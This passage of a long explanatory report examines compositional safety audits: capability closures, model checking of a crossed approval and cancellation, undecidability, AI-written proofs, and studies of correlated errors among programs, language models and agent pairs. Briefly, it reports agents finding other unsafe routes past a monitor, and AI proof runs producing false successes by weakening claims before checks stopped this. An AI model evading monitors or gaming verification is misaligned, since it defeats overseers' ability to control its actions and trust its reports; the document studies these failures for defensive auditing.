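Spera also measures the gain from adding a capability to a system by counting the new items in the closure. Spera says this gain shows diminishing returns, meaning a capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set within it. If that were true, a standard theorem would guarantee that someone who repeatedly picked the capability with the largest immediate gain would achieve at least 63 per cent of the best total possible with that number of picks.

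The size of a closure does not always have diminishing returns, although the proof in *Safety is Non-Compositional* assumes it does. Spera's own three-capability example is a counterexample. Starting from nothing, adding *u* alone or *v* alone increases the closure's size by 1, but adding both increases it by 3, because together they also produce *f*. Adding *v* therefore increases the size by 2 once *u* is present, instead of 1. Diminishing returns fail because some rules need joint inputs.

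The guarantee then fails badly. Suppose an auditor wants to know which two purchases would extend the agency's powers most. Two ordinary tools each bring one further capability, so each has a gain of 2, counting the tool itself. Two other tools bring nothing further on their own but together unlock 100 further capabilities. If she picks the largest immediate gain each time, she chooses the two ordinary tools and gains 4 capabilities instead of the 102 she would get from the other pair. The method misses the kind of combination that an audit for compositional failures is meant to find.

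A similar gap affects what Spera calls the safe audit surface, a three-part map of what a system could do next. The first part lists the capabilities that the system can already reach, but only through joint-input rules. The second, the near-miss frontier, lists the missing input of every rule that lacks exactly one, provided that adding it would lead to nothing forbidden. The third ranks a fixed number of capabilities by immediate gain. Spera claims that the map is complete, meaning that every capability the system could safely acquire is either on it or reachable from something on it.

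The proof depends on a lemma that every safe addition the system cannot already reach must lie on the near-miss frontier. The lemma fails if the agency already issues demands without review but has neither record matching nor income estimates. Adding either one alone would be safe, but the calculation rule lacks both, so neither is its single missing input. The demand rule lacks only the debt figure, and adding that would produce the forbidden demand. The frontier is therefore empty, even though the agency has two safe additions available.

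The ranking doesn't reliably fill the gap. Record matching and income estimates each have a gain of only 1, so a short list of more productive tools would omit both. The ranking can also include unsafe additions such as the debt figure, which has the same gain of 1 and isn't excluded by the definition. An auditor can get a correct list of safe next steps more simply by adding each unreached capability in turn and running the closure. She would still have to check the minimal unsafe sets to see that record matching would bring the agency closer to the forbidden demand.

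### How common joint dependencies are

*Safety is Non-Compositional* reports that 383 of 900 tool-use traces (42.6 per cent) contained at least one joint dependency. The traces came from ToolBench and TaskBench, two public collections of tasks for language models that use tools. The same team processed both collections with the same method. The paper also describes two other datasets, but replication on those was still to come.

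The same study compared planners, which are programs that decide what an agent does next. On a subset of traces with joint dependencies and uneven delays, an ordinary workflow planner started a step before all its inputs were ready in 38.2 per cent of cases. Spera's planner never did, because it is designed to start a step only when all the inputs are present. Spera later describes each premature start as two safe sets whose union reaches something forbidden, but the study did not measure safety incidents, and a step that starts too early may simply fail and have to run again. The later paper also attributes the 42.6 per cent to a telecoms deployment with 12 capabilities, which doesn't match the original account.

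Most joint dependencies are probably harmless. Spera derived 34 rules from MultiWOZ, a public collection of conversations about hotels, trains and restaurants, and 25 of them had more than one input. The largest rule uses five inputs to produce a hotel booking: a hotel the system has found, a name, a day, the number of people and the length of the stay. To show that two safe sets of capabilities could be unsafe when combined here, Spera made the hotel booking the forbidden outcome, even though such a system is meant to book hotels. The figures suggest that an auditor who considers capabilities one at a time will overlook many of a system's connections, but they don't measure how many of those connections lead to harm.

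### What the auditor has to supply

The closure is only as complete as the list of rules. Spera says that all the safety guarantees depend on having captured every capability the system activates. If a capability or a rule is missing, the algorithm will classify a dangerous set as safe, and nothing in the output will show the error. Vesely and colleagues warned of the same problem with fault trees. If the model of a system is grossly in error, so is any decision based on it, and the analysis can be no more comprehensive than the boundary the analyst draws around the system. If an auditor draws the boundary around the agency's own software and leaves out the tax office's annual totals, the list will be missing a calculation rule.

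Learning the rules from records doesn't remove this problem. In the MultiWOZ study, Spera kept a rule only if its output followed its inputs at least 75 per cent of the time. With 100 or more examples per rule, a rule whose true rate is below 60 per cent has only about a 1 per cent chance of passing. This helps keep out false rules, but missing a real rule is more dangerous in a safety audit. The 75 per cent threshold would discard a combination that leads to a wrongful demand in one case out of ten.

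Someone also has to understand each interaction before writing it down as a rule. In the earlier case of the claimant paid every four weeks, the auditor could write a rule that dated payments, calendar-month totals and four-weekly wages together produce a wrong refusal. But to write it she must already have found the failure, so computing the closure adds nothing. The method is most useful when the knowledge is spread across teams. One team may know that matching and estimating produce an unverified figure, and another may know that figures in a certain file result in letters. Neither team has to see the whole chain, because the algorithm joins the two rules.

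People also have to choose the forbidden outcomes, and they can easily choose badly. Boeing gives the example of a lawnmower manufacturer, who would naturally name injury to the operator as the worst event. A blade that flies off and kills a passer-by might matter more, and the event to analyse may be the loss of the nut that holds the blade. If the agency's auditor forbade only demands sent to the wrong person, the closure would not flag a demand sent to the right person for a debt she doesn't owe.

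Because a rule can fire only on capabilities that are present, adding a capability can never make an unsafe set safe. Real safeguards can make an unsafe system safe, so the auditor can't represent them as added capabilities. If the agency hires officers to check every demand, she has to include a capability called "issue demands without review" from the start and then remove it, rather than add one called "review". Spera assumes that capabilities are never lost during the period under analysis, so the auditor has to run the closure again after any removal.

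The closure doesn't account for order or timing either, so it includes the forbidden demand even if the agency always deletes its matched records before making any estimates. It also treats a combination that occurs daily the same as one that occurs once in a century. Fault tree analysts deal with this by collecting failure data and calculating the probability of the top event. Spera has proposed giving each rule a probability of firing, and says the calculation is fast if the rules fire independently. But even with independent rules, treating two routes to an outcome as separate chances gives the wrong probability when the routes share an uncertain step. Suppose record matching works for half of all claimants, and once it has worked, each of two programs is certain to issue a demand. The chance of a demand is 0.5, but treating the two programs as separate chances gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

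## Checking behaviour over time, and where checking becomes impossible or too costly

Some compositional failures occur only when events happen in a particular order. A closure can't reveal these, because it ignores order. Auditors can look for them with model checking, in which a program searches every state that a formal model can reach for one that breaks a stated rule. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, invented the method independently in the early 1980s.

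### An approval and a cancellation cross

Suppose people apply for the agency's supplement through a web portal and can withdraw their claims until the agency approves them. The portal and the payments office keep separate records and send each other messages.

In the portal, a claim is open, approved or cancelled. While it is open, the claimant can press a button that marks it as cancelled and sends a cancellation to the office. If an approval arrives first, the portal marks the claim as approved and removes the button. The portal discards any approval that arrives for a cancelled claim.

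In the office, a claim is waiting, paying or closed. While it is waiting, an officer can approve it, which starts the payments and sends an approval to the portal. If a cancellation arrives while the claim is waiting, the office closes the claim. Once payments have started, the office discards cancellations as too late.

These conditions are the components' states, and the moves between them are transitions. The model checker combines the components into a product, in which each joint state consists of the portal's record, the office's record and any messages in transit. At most one cancellation and one approval can be in transit, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations.

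The auditor also needs a rule that must always hold. Here, the rule is that the office must not be paying a claim that the portal shows as cancelled, unless a message is in transit. The exception is needed because the two records can disagree briefly even when everything works.

The model checker starts from a new claim and follows every possible transition from each state it reaches, until it finds no new states. Only 9 of the 36 combinations are reachable, but one of them breaks the rule. The checker then prints this counterexample trace.

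| Step | Portal's record | Office's record | In transit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | open | waiting | nothing |
| The claimant cancels | cancelled | waiting | cancellation |
| An officer approves the claim | cancelled | paying | cancellation and approval |
| The office discards the cancellation | cancelled | paying | approval |
| The portal discards the approval | cancelled | paying | nothing |

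The agency is now paying someone who thinks she has withdrawn, and may later want the money back. Both components followed their specifications at every step. Testers could easily miss the problem, because on a test machine the messages arrive almost instantly and hardly ever cross. An unlucky ordering of updates by two automated programs set off Amazon's large cloud outage in October 2025.

The office could repair the fault by stopping the payments when a late cancellation arrives, or the portal could repair it by changing a cancelled claim to approved when an approval arrives and telling the claimant that she was too late. A model checker would pass either repair on its own. But if both teams make their repairs without telling each other, and the messages then cross, the claim ends up closed in the office and approved in the portal, and the claimant waits for money that never comes. The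 auditor's rule forbids only payments on cancelled claims, so it would not catch this. She would need a broader rule that the two records must agree whenever no message is in transit.

### Checking one component at a time

With many large components, the product soon becomes too big to explore. Contracts can make it unnecessary to build the product. In an example from *FM-Agent* (2026), if *x* is greater than 0 before a program sets *y* to *x* + 1, then *y* is greater than 1 afterwards. Whoever calls this code must make sure that *x* is greater than 0, and can then rely on *y* being greater than 1 without knowing how the code works.

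The assume-guarantee rule applies the same idea to whole components. If component M1 guarantees P whenever an assumption A holds, and component M2 guarantees A, together they guarantee P. The auditor checks M1 against A, which stands in for M2, and separately checks that M2 satisfies A. If each component has 1,000 states, their product can have a million, but if a two-state machine can express A, each check involves at most about 2,000 joint states.

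In the crossing case, M1 is the office and P is the property that the office never pays a cancelled claim. A is the condition that no cancellation reaches the office after it approves the claim. If A holds, the office guarantees P. The portal can't guarantee A, because it accepts cancellations until the approval arrives. The auditor learns this by checking only the portal. The same kind of check would have exposed the fault with four-weekly wages, because the income feed never guaranteed what the eligibility rule assumed.

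Someone has to find an A that is strong enough for M1 to rely on and weak enough for M2 to meet. The reasoning must also not be circular. Suppose the office guarantees that its record is right if the portal's is, and the portal guarantees that its record is right if the office's is. Both guarantees hold even when both records are wrong. The argument is sound if both records start right and each component relies only on what the other did earlier, because each step then follows from the one before.

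A valid proof gives no protection when its assumption is false in practice. Suppose the agency uses a timetable to stop cancellations and approvals from crossing. The portal accepts cancellations only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., and the office approves claims only between midnight and 2 a.m. If no message takes longer than six hours, every cancellation arrives before approvals begin, and every approval arrives before the portal reopens. Then a fault delays a cancellation for nine hours. By the time it arrives, the office has approved the claim, so it discards the cancellation and pays, even though both components still meet their contracts.

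*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a component report when its assumptions fail or its information is too uncertain, so that a monitor can switch to a simpler, verified fallback. The payments office could similarly hold the payment and alert an officer whenever a cancellation arrives late. But such a monitor needs a sign that the assumption has failed, so it would miss a cancellation that never arrives.

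Another approach is to stop the components from acting separately. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, describes coordinators that allow a shared step only if every component involved agrees to it and the step satisfies the coordinator's own conditions. Coordinators can have coordinators above them. A computer-checked proof in the paper shows that if every component and coordinator meets its local obligations, the whole hierarchy meets the specification at the top. Such a coordinator would prevent the agency from recording an approval and a cancellation of the same claim at once, but someone would still have to prove that the real software behaves like the model.

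A system that refused every claim would satisfy any list of prohibitions, so an auditor who checks only for forbidden outcomes could approve a coordinator that blocks everything. Gopinath therefore sets a lower bound as well as an upper one, requiring the system to be able to do everything on a list of required behaviours.

### When a component's errors can only be estimated

Writing a contract for a learned model is much harder. Nobody can define exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so nobody can prove that a detector recognises them all. But researchers can measure how often the detector fails and give the model checker a range of error rates.

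In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) analysed a car with automatic emergency braking. They modelled the brakes and the car's motion with standard methods, and built a second model, of the camera and detector, from data that paired the detector's outputs with the true situation. For each situation, the second model gives a range of probabilities that the detector will respond. The range allows for limited data and for differences within a situation, since a detector may do better at 20 metres than at 24 even if the model puts both in the same distance band. They then combined the two models and calculated the lowest probability of safe braking that the ranges allow.

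They proved that, with high probability, this figure does not overstate the real system's safety. They tested the method in a driving simulator with an artificial detector and with YOLO11, an existing object detector. The calculated bounds were cautious enough in both cases, but those from simpler methods were not. The proof covers the detector in conditions like those in the data, so if the data came from dry roads, it would give little assurance about a car in snow.

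Some invented numbers show why the ranges matter. Suppose a car gets three looks at an obstacle before it is too late to brake, and the detector misses between 1 and 4 per cent of obstacles at each look. In the worst case the car hits 0.04³ of them, or 64 per million. An engineer who used a single estimate of 2 per cent would calculate 8 per million. Both calculations assume the three misses are independent. If whatever hides the obstacle at the first look also hides it at the next two, the worst case is 4 per cent, or 40,000 per million, which is 625 times higher than 64 per million. The auditor should therefore ask whether the model includes conditions that persist from one look to the next, such as fog.

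Errors can also accumulate as a vehicle moves, and a bound that covers the worst error everywhere may be too loose to prove anything. Turnquist (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, calculates tighter bounds by letting them vary with the state of the system. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson and colleagues, 2025) splits a journey into scenarios and combines the results, even if their order is unknown in advance. The researchers applied the method to models of an aircraft taxiway guidance system and a small racing car.

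### How quickly the work grows

Ten components with ten states each can have 10^10, or 10 billion, joint states. A program that explores a million states a second would take just under three hours to explore them all. Twenty such components can have 10^20 joint states, and the same program would take about three million years. Researchers call this growth state explosion.

These numbers are upper limits, and a particular system may be far easier to check. In the crossing case, three quarters of the combinations were unreachable. If the ten components are identical and interchangeable, the checker needs to record only how many are in each state, which leaves 92,378 possibilities instead of 10 billion. An auditor therefore can't tell from the number of components alone whether a check is feasible, and trying the check is usually worthwhile.

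No known method avoids the explosion in every case, and there is good reason to think none exists. Deciding whether communicating finite components can reach a forbidden state is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve such a problem quickly in every case.

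Small components can be this hard to check because together they can act as a computer's memory. If 100 two-state components are connected so that they count in binary, and the forbidden state is the one in which they all show 1, the shortest counterexample has about 10^30 steps. Closures avoid this difficulty because a capability, once gained, is never lost, whereas components can keep returning to earlier states in new combinations.

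PSPACE-completeness concerns the worst cases across all possible systems. A fixed system with finitely many states can always be checked completely in principle, and the check may be quick. Few benefits agencies have reason to build a payments system that resembles a worst case such as a 100-digit binary counter.

### Questions that no algorithm can settle in general

An agency might want to know whether its claims software is safe however many copies run at once. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm, even with unlimited time, can answer this kind of question correctly for every family of finite systems with no limit on their size. Ichiro Suzuki showed two years later that this is true even when the components are identical and connected in a ring.

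The proofs again treat components as memory, with each copy holding one piece of a computer's memory. Asking whether some number of copies could reach a forbidden state is then like asking whether a program with unlimited memory will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer the second question for every program.

The result means that the auditor can't count on a general tool to extend her approval of twelve copies to thirteen. It doesn't apply if the agency runs exactly twelve copies, because she then has a finite system to check. It also doesn't rule out a proof that one particular design is safe with any number of copies. Without such a proof, the agency should either cap the number of copies or repeat the check when it adds more.

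Henry Gordon Rice proved a broader result, published in 1953. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, no algorithm can detect forbidden repayment demands in every program. For any program that does not issue demands, a second program could run the first and then issue a forbidden demand. The second program would issue the demand only if the first one finished. An algorithm that could detect forbidden demands in every program could therefore tell whether any program finishes, which Turing had proved impossible.

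Rice's theorem allows proofs about particular programs, and it allows tools that sometimes return "don't know". Many decision rules are simple enough to check completely. To test the agency's eligibility rule for every constant four-weekly wage in whole pounds up to £2,000, an auditor needs to combine 2,000 wages with 28 possible first paydays. That makes 56,000 cases for any given year, which a laptop can run in moments.

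The theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. But checking every possible state is still impractical for larger programs, since a single kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 of them. Engineers who want certainty about how such programs behave have to prove it by reasoning about the code, and until recently that took years of expert work.

### Proofs that AI now writes

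AI has greatly reduced the work such proofs take. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned each test into a claim about every input up to a certain size. Claude then wrote a proof of the claim, and a separate program, Rocq, checked it.

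Claude proved that for each of 239 entry points, the test program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs apply to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory, and the libraries may still have other bugs. The work took a few weeks. Claude had to patch some code first, and it could not prove some targets.

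Two of these limits matter a great deal for compositional failures. The proofs cover only single-threaded programs, so they don't address events that pass between programs running at the same time. And a program that never crashes can still make the wrong decision. The agency's eligibility rule could have a proof of this type and still refuse people who are paid every four weeks.

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Google came closer to a guarantee for a whole system. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the software behind Signal, the encrypted messaging protocol. The proof connects properties of the protocol, such as keeping past messages secret after a later break-in, to the unmodified machine code. A program checks the agents' roughly 6.5 million lines of proof, so people don't have to read them, but they do have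 to trust about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and the required properties. Cryptographers have spent decades defining such properties precisely, but nobody has done this for a fair benefits decision.

Proofs about AI agents are at an earlier stage. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safety rules for agents built on language models. Four of the studies used model checking. Most methods that check an agent's plan before it runs need a finite workflow fixed in advance, and an agent that chooses its next step as it goes doesn't have one.

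According to the review, specification is the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models preserved the meaning of task descriptions only 25 to 34 per cent of the time when translating them into a formal planning language. Newer models may well do better. But when a task is mistranslated, a model checker can still give a correct answer about the mistranslated version, and an auditor who sees only that answer would have no reason to doubt it.

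Dantas and colleagues also describe a study in which a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions by agents handling transactions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is one study, and the reviewers give seven of their nine main findings the lowest certainty rating, but the result fits the broader pattern that checking each step need not make the whole task safe.

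### Whether cheaper proofs of components help with the whole

By definition, proofs that every component meets its specification can't prevent a compositional failure, however easy they become to produce. In the crossing case, the portal and the office would both pass, and a proof that each did what its team intended would make people less likely to suspect the failure.

Proofs that take less work help when the components' specifications are derived from what the whole system must do. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) describes this approach for software libraries, whose requirements often concern how calls combine and how memory changes between them. The method first derives what each function must guarantee from the library's requirements and from what the calling code requires. It then proves that the functions meet these guarantees and that the guarantees support the rules for using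 the library as a whole. For the agency, this would mean starting from "pay only people who still want the supplement" and deriving what the office must do with a late cancellation.

AI can also work out some of the assumptions between components. In *VERDICT* (2026), AI agents verify many functions of a program at once, each starting from assumptions about the others and revising them when they conflict. The system proved the absence of certain runtime errors in programs of over 20,000 lines, whereas earlier automated methods had managed about 1,000. However, all the information the agents needed was in the code, and they could not learn from code alone that, for example, some employers pay every four weeks.

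Proving that a single component works correctly can help protect the whole system if that component limits how the others interact. Proofcraft (2026), a company that verifies software, announced in August that it had completed the security proofs for the seL4 operating system kernel on a widely used type of processor. Under listed assumptions, the kernel keeps the programs running on it apart, so an attack on an unimportant program can't spread to a critical one. This separation blocks many of the unforeseen pathways that Rushby warned about on shared computers, but it doesn't stop harmful messages sent over permitted connections, such as the wage payments in the income feed.

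Cost is becoming a smaller obstacle, at least for some kinds of software. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates that AI-written proofs cost a few dollars per line of code on average, with wide variation. At three dollars a line, proofs for a 20,000-line program would cost $60,000. A benefits system would probably cost more because it usually lacks the exact mathematical description that cryptographic code comes with, and much of the money would probably be spent on deciding what to prove.

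People also have to make sure that the AI proves what they asked for. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), people wrote the contracts and the AI was not allowed to change them. After earlier runs had produced false successes, automatic checks rejected attempts to weaken the claim or add unproved assumptions, though these checks stop only the tricks that the researchers had thought of.

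Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specifying and modelling the system becomes the bottleneck. Their company sells verification services, so they have an interest in this claim, but the crossing case supports it. Anyone can explore its nine reachable states by hand in a few minutes. It is harder to find out that both components discard late messages, since one team wrote the portal's specification and another wrote the office's.

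## Experiments on whether components fail on the same cases

A specification for a language model or a human reviewer usually has to allow some errors, such as missing up to 5 per cent of wrong decisions. Two reviewers can both meet that specification and still let through far more wrong decisions than the agency expected if they miss the same ones. Their separate error rates don't show how much their misses overlap, so researchers have run components on the same cases and counted how often they fail together.

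### What separate error rates can tell an auditor

Suppose the benefits agency's process has twenty steps and each works 99 per cent of the time. If the steps fail independently, meaning that a failure at one doesn't change the chance of a failure at another, all twenty work about 82 per cent of the time (0.99^20). Suppose also that two reviewers check every repayment demand, and each misses 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Both miss 0.25 per cent of the wrong demands (0.05 × 0.05) if their misses are independent, but 5 per cent if they miss exactly the same ones, because the second reviewer then catches nothing the first missed.

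The Fréchet bounds hold whether or not components fail independently. The chance that every component works is at most the success rate of the worst one. It is at least 100 per cent minus the sum of the failure rates, which is the result when no two components fail on the same case. For the twenty steps, the range is 80 to 99 per cent, so the usual figure of 82 per cent, which assumes independence, is already close to the worst case. For the two reviewers, joint misses can range from zero to 5 per cent, and the upper limit is twenty times the figure under independence.

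With four components that each work 75 per cent of the time, the guaranteed floor on the system's success rate is zero, because if each fails on a different quarter of the cases, no case gets through all four. If the failures were independent, 32 per cent of cases would get through, and if all four components failed on the same cases, 75 per cent would. In general, the floor for *m* components is zero whenever their average success rate is 1 − 1/*m* or less.

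When components fail on the same cases, a chain in which every step must work becomes more reliable, because the failures fall on fewer cases, but a system with reviewers or backups, where one success is enough, becomes less reliable. An auditor who assumes that components fail independently will therefore tend to underestimate the reliability of chains and overestimate that of systems with reviewers or backups.

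Engineers who assess backup equipment often allow for overlap with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from causes affecting all the copies at once, such as a power cut. If the beta factor for the two reviewers is 10 per cent, a tenth of each one's misses, or 0.5 per cent of wrong demands, get past both for a shared reason. Independent misses add about 0.2 per cent, for a total of 0.7 per cent, almost three times the independent figure. Adding a third or a tenth reviewer who is subject to the same shared cause can't bring the total below 0.5 per cent. A beta factor has to come from records of joint failures or from experience with similar equipment, because it can't be derived from separate failure rates.

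### Programs written separately

Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently, so that they could run all the versions and take the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests.

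Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random cases. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. Students who had worked separately, some at different universities, had made the same mistakes. For example, more than one checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring an angle, but allowed for only one of the two possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not apply to other programs and did not mean that using multiple versions was useless.

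Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents that write software. The new experiment combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, whereas about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Every agent received the same specification, and many of the joint failures came from its difficult or ambiguous parts.

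Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the vote would have failed less than once in the million cases, so an engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated its reliability. More than two thirds of the 17,296 possible trios never failed, which means that the rest averaged about 416 failures each. An agency that picked three programs without testing them together might have done no better than with one.

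### Models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one public set of results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. In another set, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, and don't show how often both were wrong. A check that relies on disagreement between reviewers will miss an error when both give the same wrong answer.

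The researchers also simulated hiring with real résumés. Twenty firms offered the same job, and each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About a fifth of the applicants got no interviews. If the firms had picked at random, only 0.75^20, or 0.3 per cent, would have got none. Shared error accounts for only part of this difference, since firms filling the same job ought to agree about applicants who are clearly unsuitable.

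McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Disagreement*, measured how often two components are both wrong. They used two simple classifiers to rate the severity of 82,332 records of network traffic, some of them from simulated attacks. One classifier combined the votes of many decision trees, and the other looked up the most similar past cases. They were wrong on 19.3 and 19.7 per cent of records. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8 per cent of records, but both were wrong on 13.4 per cent, 3.53 times as many. The two methods were quite different, but both had learned from the same records and used the same 30 facts about each connection.

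Their system treated disagreement between the classifiers as a warning, and 57 per cent of its errors occurred when the two agreed. A version of one classifier with more trees was slightly more accurate but disagreed less often with the other. The share of records whose severity the system underrated rose from 1.83 to 2.18 per cent. The researchers had also changed the inputs, and the differences are small, so this is only weak evidence that improving a component can weaken a check. When they repeated the study on hospital readmissions, the errors were much less correlated (0.28 instead of 0.61), so an auditor shouldn't apply the figure of 3.53 to another system.

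A common remedy for shared errors is to choose the second model from a different family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had 15 models judge whether statements were true and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent when they read the verdicts another way.

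The arithmetic explains why the gain was so small. If two reviewers each miss a share *p* of wrong decisions and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss a share *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*) of those decisions. When *p* is 25 per cent, the first term alone is more than 6 per cent, however different the reviewers are. When *p* is 5 per cent, the first term is only 0.25 per cent, and a correlation of 0.36 adds 1.7 percentage points. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would then cut joint misses by about a quarter, from 1.96 to 1.49 per cent. Choosing different models is therefore likely to matter more for reviewers who seldom make mistakes.

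### More than two reviewers

Individual failure rates and pairwise overlaps don't determine how often three or more components all fail on the same case. Suppose three reviewers see the same 100 wrong demands, each misses 10, and each pair has 4 misses in common. All three may have missed the same 4, in which case 4 wrong demands go out. Or each pair may share a different 4, in which case every demand is caught by at least one reviewer.

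Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general version of this and measures how often all the models in a group fail on the same problem. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 language models, including leading ones from mid-2026. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, so no system that votes among their answers or picks one of them can get those problems right. A standard statistical model fitted to the joint errors of every pair predicted 2.3 per cent. Seventeen problems are not many, but even the low end of the margin of error, 3.0 per cent, is above that prediction.

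Models also failed together more often without answer options. At least one model correctly answered each of 79 multiple-choice science questions, but when Chen removed the options, there were 10 questions that no model got right. A large group of models will usually include one that guesses the right option, so an auditor who tests reviewers with multiple-choice questions may undercount joint failures.

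*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for nine language models that acted as judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

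### Two agents that share a model

These studies mostly compared components without changing them. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, instead kept one agent the same and changed the model behind the other. They fixed their hypotheses, sample sizes and main analysis in advance. In each of 18,000 runs, one agent did a retail or financial task, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit, and handed over to a second agent. Ordinary code scored the results, so no judging model could add errors.

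The first agent always ran Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, and failed on 38 to 39 per cent of runs. The second agent ran another copy of Mistral Small, a smaller model from the same vendor (Ministral 8B), or Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each pairing had 6,000 runs.

| Second agent | Its failure rate | When the first agent failed | When the first agent succeeded | Both failed, as a share of runs where either did |
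|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 37.2% | 92.0% | 1.4% | 90.0% |
| Different model, same vendor | 50.8% | 97.2% | 20.8% | 73.6% |
| Different model, different vendor | 36.9% | 87.3% | 6.0% | 79.5% |

If two copies of one model had failed independently, both would have failed on 14.6 per cent of runs, but both failed on 36.3 per cent. An agency that used the second copy as a backup, assuming independence, would have had about two and a half times as many joint failures as it expected. The experiment required both agents to succeed, so the overlap in failures helped. Both succeeded on 60 per cent of runs, compared with the 38 per cent expected under independence.

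The last column is misleading in showing more overlap when both the vendor and the model were changed than when only the model was. The smaller model from the same vendor often failed alone, and those extra failures dilute its overlap. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also compared odds ratios, which depend less on how often each agent fails. An odds ratio here is the odds that the second agent fails after the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails after the first has succeeded. It was about 780 for the same model, 131 for a different model from the same vendor, and 107 for a different vendor.

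The drop from 780 is far too large to be chance, and the researchers found a similar drop in two other arrangements of agents. The difference between 131 and 107 could easily be chance, and changing the vendor had mixed results in the other arrangements, so the prediction that a new vendor would further reduce the association failed. The researchers disclose that they chose the odds ratio as their main measure after seeing the data, but changing the model helped on all five measures they used.

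A bad handover from the first agent could explain only some of the joint failures, because agents also failed together in an arrangement where three of them received each task separately and never saw one another's work. Two of the three always ran Mistral Small, and in 83 to 85 per cent of the runs where at least one of those two failed, both did. Changing the model left most of the association in place, probably because some tasks are hard for every model.

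The experiment has several limitations. The replacement models differed from Mistral Small in ability as well as identity, and the study tried only one replacement of each type. It covered two kinds of work, and its main runs used only mid-sized open models. Chen's results show that stronger models also fail together, but not how much a second copy of the same strong model adds to these shared failures. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that develops the software being evaluated, although the team has released the code that produces its figures.

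### Turning joint runs into a guarantee

An auditor who knows how often each component fails, and how often each pair fails together, may still be unable to calculate how reliable the whole system is. In the earlier example of three reviewers, a statistical model of dependence fitted only to these rates gives the same estimate whether 4 wrong demands go out or none, so the estimate must be wrong in at least one of the two cases. More data of the same kind would make the rates more precise but would not show which case the auditor is in.

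Bhardwaj and colleagues built an example in which this gets worse as the data grows. Three components each work on 60 per cent of cases, and their pairwise figures exactly match those of a standard dependence model. The model predicts that all three work on 39.2 per cent of cases, but the true figure is 33.0 per cent. They simulated data from this system and calculated a lower limit for that figure, which should be at or below the truth in 95 per cent of trials. With 250 cases, the limit was at or below the truth in only 36 per cent of trials. With 2,000 cases, this fell to 1 per cent, because the extra data only narrowed the margin of error around the wrong figure. They chose the example to be as bad as possible for the model, but the maths problems that all 67 of Chen's models got wrong suggest that real data can depart from such dependence models too.

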